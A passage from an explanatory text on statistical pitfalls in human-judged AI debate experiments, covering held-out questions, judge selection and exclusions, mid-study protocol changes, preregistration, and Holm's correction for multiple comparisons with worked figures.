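Held-out questions remove this bias. Khan and colleagues ran the main test on 47 questions they had not used in the trials, so a setup that merely suited the trial questions had no advantage. This protection works only once, because if they had disliked the result, changed the prompt and tested the same 47 questions again, those would have become trial questions too.

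In the trials, debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, so the conclusion didn't depend on finding one favourable setup. But testing on held-out questions from the same collection can't show whether a setup works on other tasks, and it doesn't remove the effect of the judges' five weeks of practice.

Confidence intervals don't cover the choice of setup either. Elasky and colleagues' first estimate of the gain for the larger Qwen pair had an interval of 0.105 to 0.178. A simpler judge prompt halved the gain to 0.073, well below that interval. The interval covers only how the result might vary with other problems and the same prompt, and here the prompt mattered more than the sample of problems.

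### Who stays in the sample

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training phase and a test phase. They based the selection on how often judges agreed with one another and on the quality of the judges' written explanations. They did not select on accuracy, because that would have used the correct answers to improve a method meant for questions without known answers.

Agreement can still identify good judges. If the other judges are right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with each of them on 74% of questions, while a judge who is right 70% of the time agrees on 62%. But filtering by agreement works badly on misleading questions, where most judges are wrong and the one who spots the bad argument looks unreliable. The 88% accuracy in debate therefore describes selected and trained judges, and recruits taken at random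 might do worse. The comparison with consultancy is safer, since the same 21 people judged both.

Excluding participants after the experiment is riskier, because the protocol can affect who is excluded. Carro and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits, some for failing an attention check about an uncontroversial detail of the topic discussed. If debates were harder to follow than consultancies, this check would remove more of the weaker readers from the debate group and raise its accuracy. Reporting exclusions by condition would let readers check for this. The study's random removals to balance prior beliefs cause no bias on average, but they discard data that a weighted average could have used.

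### Changes during data collection

Michael and colleagues settled most of their rules in pilots in late 2022, including the length limits and the judge's penalty for long debates. But they introduced consultancy four months into the main experiment and GPT-4 debaters a month later. The group of participants also changed during the experiment.

The resulting bias could favor either debate or consultancy. Some early debates had inexperienced judges, which would make debate look worse, but judges who had practiced on debates were later new to consultancy, which would hurt consultancy's results. The study's mixed model adjusts for which person judged each session, but not for how much practice that person had. Randomly assigning each session to debate or consultancy throughout the study would have solved the problem. Without random assignment, researchers can repeat the analysis using only debates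 held after consultancy began, though this leaves a smaller sample.

They also tried to collect as much data as their time and staff allowed instead of fixing the number in advance. That is harmless if the results don't influence when collection stops, and nothing suggests they did here. But a researcher who checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant one has a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

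Researchers preregister a study by publishing their main question, sample size, exclusion rules and planned test before collecting data. They can change the plan later, but readers can see the change and judge whether the results might have prompted it. A preregistered study can still be too small or compare debate with a poor baseline.

### Many tests in one paper

Even with no real effects, one test in twenty will, on average, be significant at the 5% level. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons. If debate had made no difference in any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 79% chance of at least one significant result.

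Holm's correction limits this risk. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole set at or below 5%. Here it is for Elasky and colleagues' five main comparisons:

| Pair | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
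|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | below 0.001 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Gemini | below 0.001 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Opus | 0.003 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 0.234 | 0.0250 | No |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.930 | Not reached | No |

Elasky and colleagues divided their roughly 30 comparisons into several sets, all of which they call exploratory. These five form one set, and the researchers did not correct across sets. That is reasonable if they fixed the sets from the start. A researcher who chose the set after seeing the results could make the correction mild enough to keep a result significant, so Holm's method works best with preregistration. If ignoring clustering has made the p-values too small, Holm's method can't fix that either.

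The stricter threshold requires a larger sample. With five tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, and detecting a difference between 84% and 74% at that level takes about 380 judgements per protocol instead of 256. In Carro and colleagues' study, Holm's correction raised the p-value for the main debate condition from about 0.003 to 0.028. A result needs an original p-value of about 0.005 or less to stay significant after a correction of that size. With 92 judges, a true gain of ten points would produce a p-value that low only about 20% of the time.
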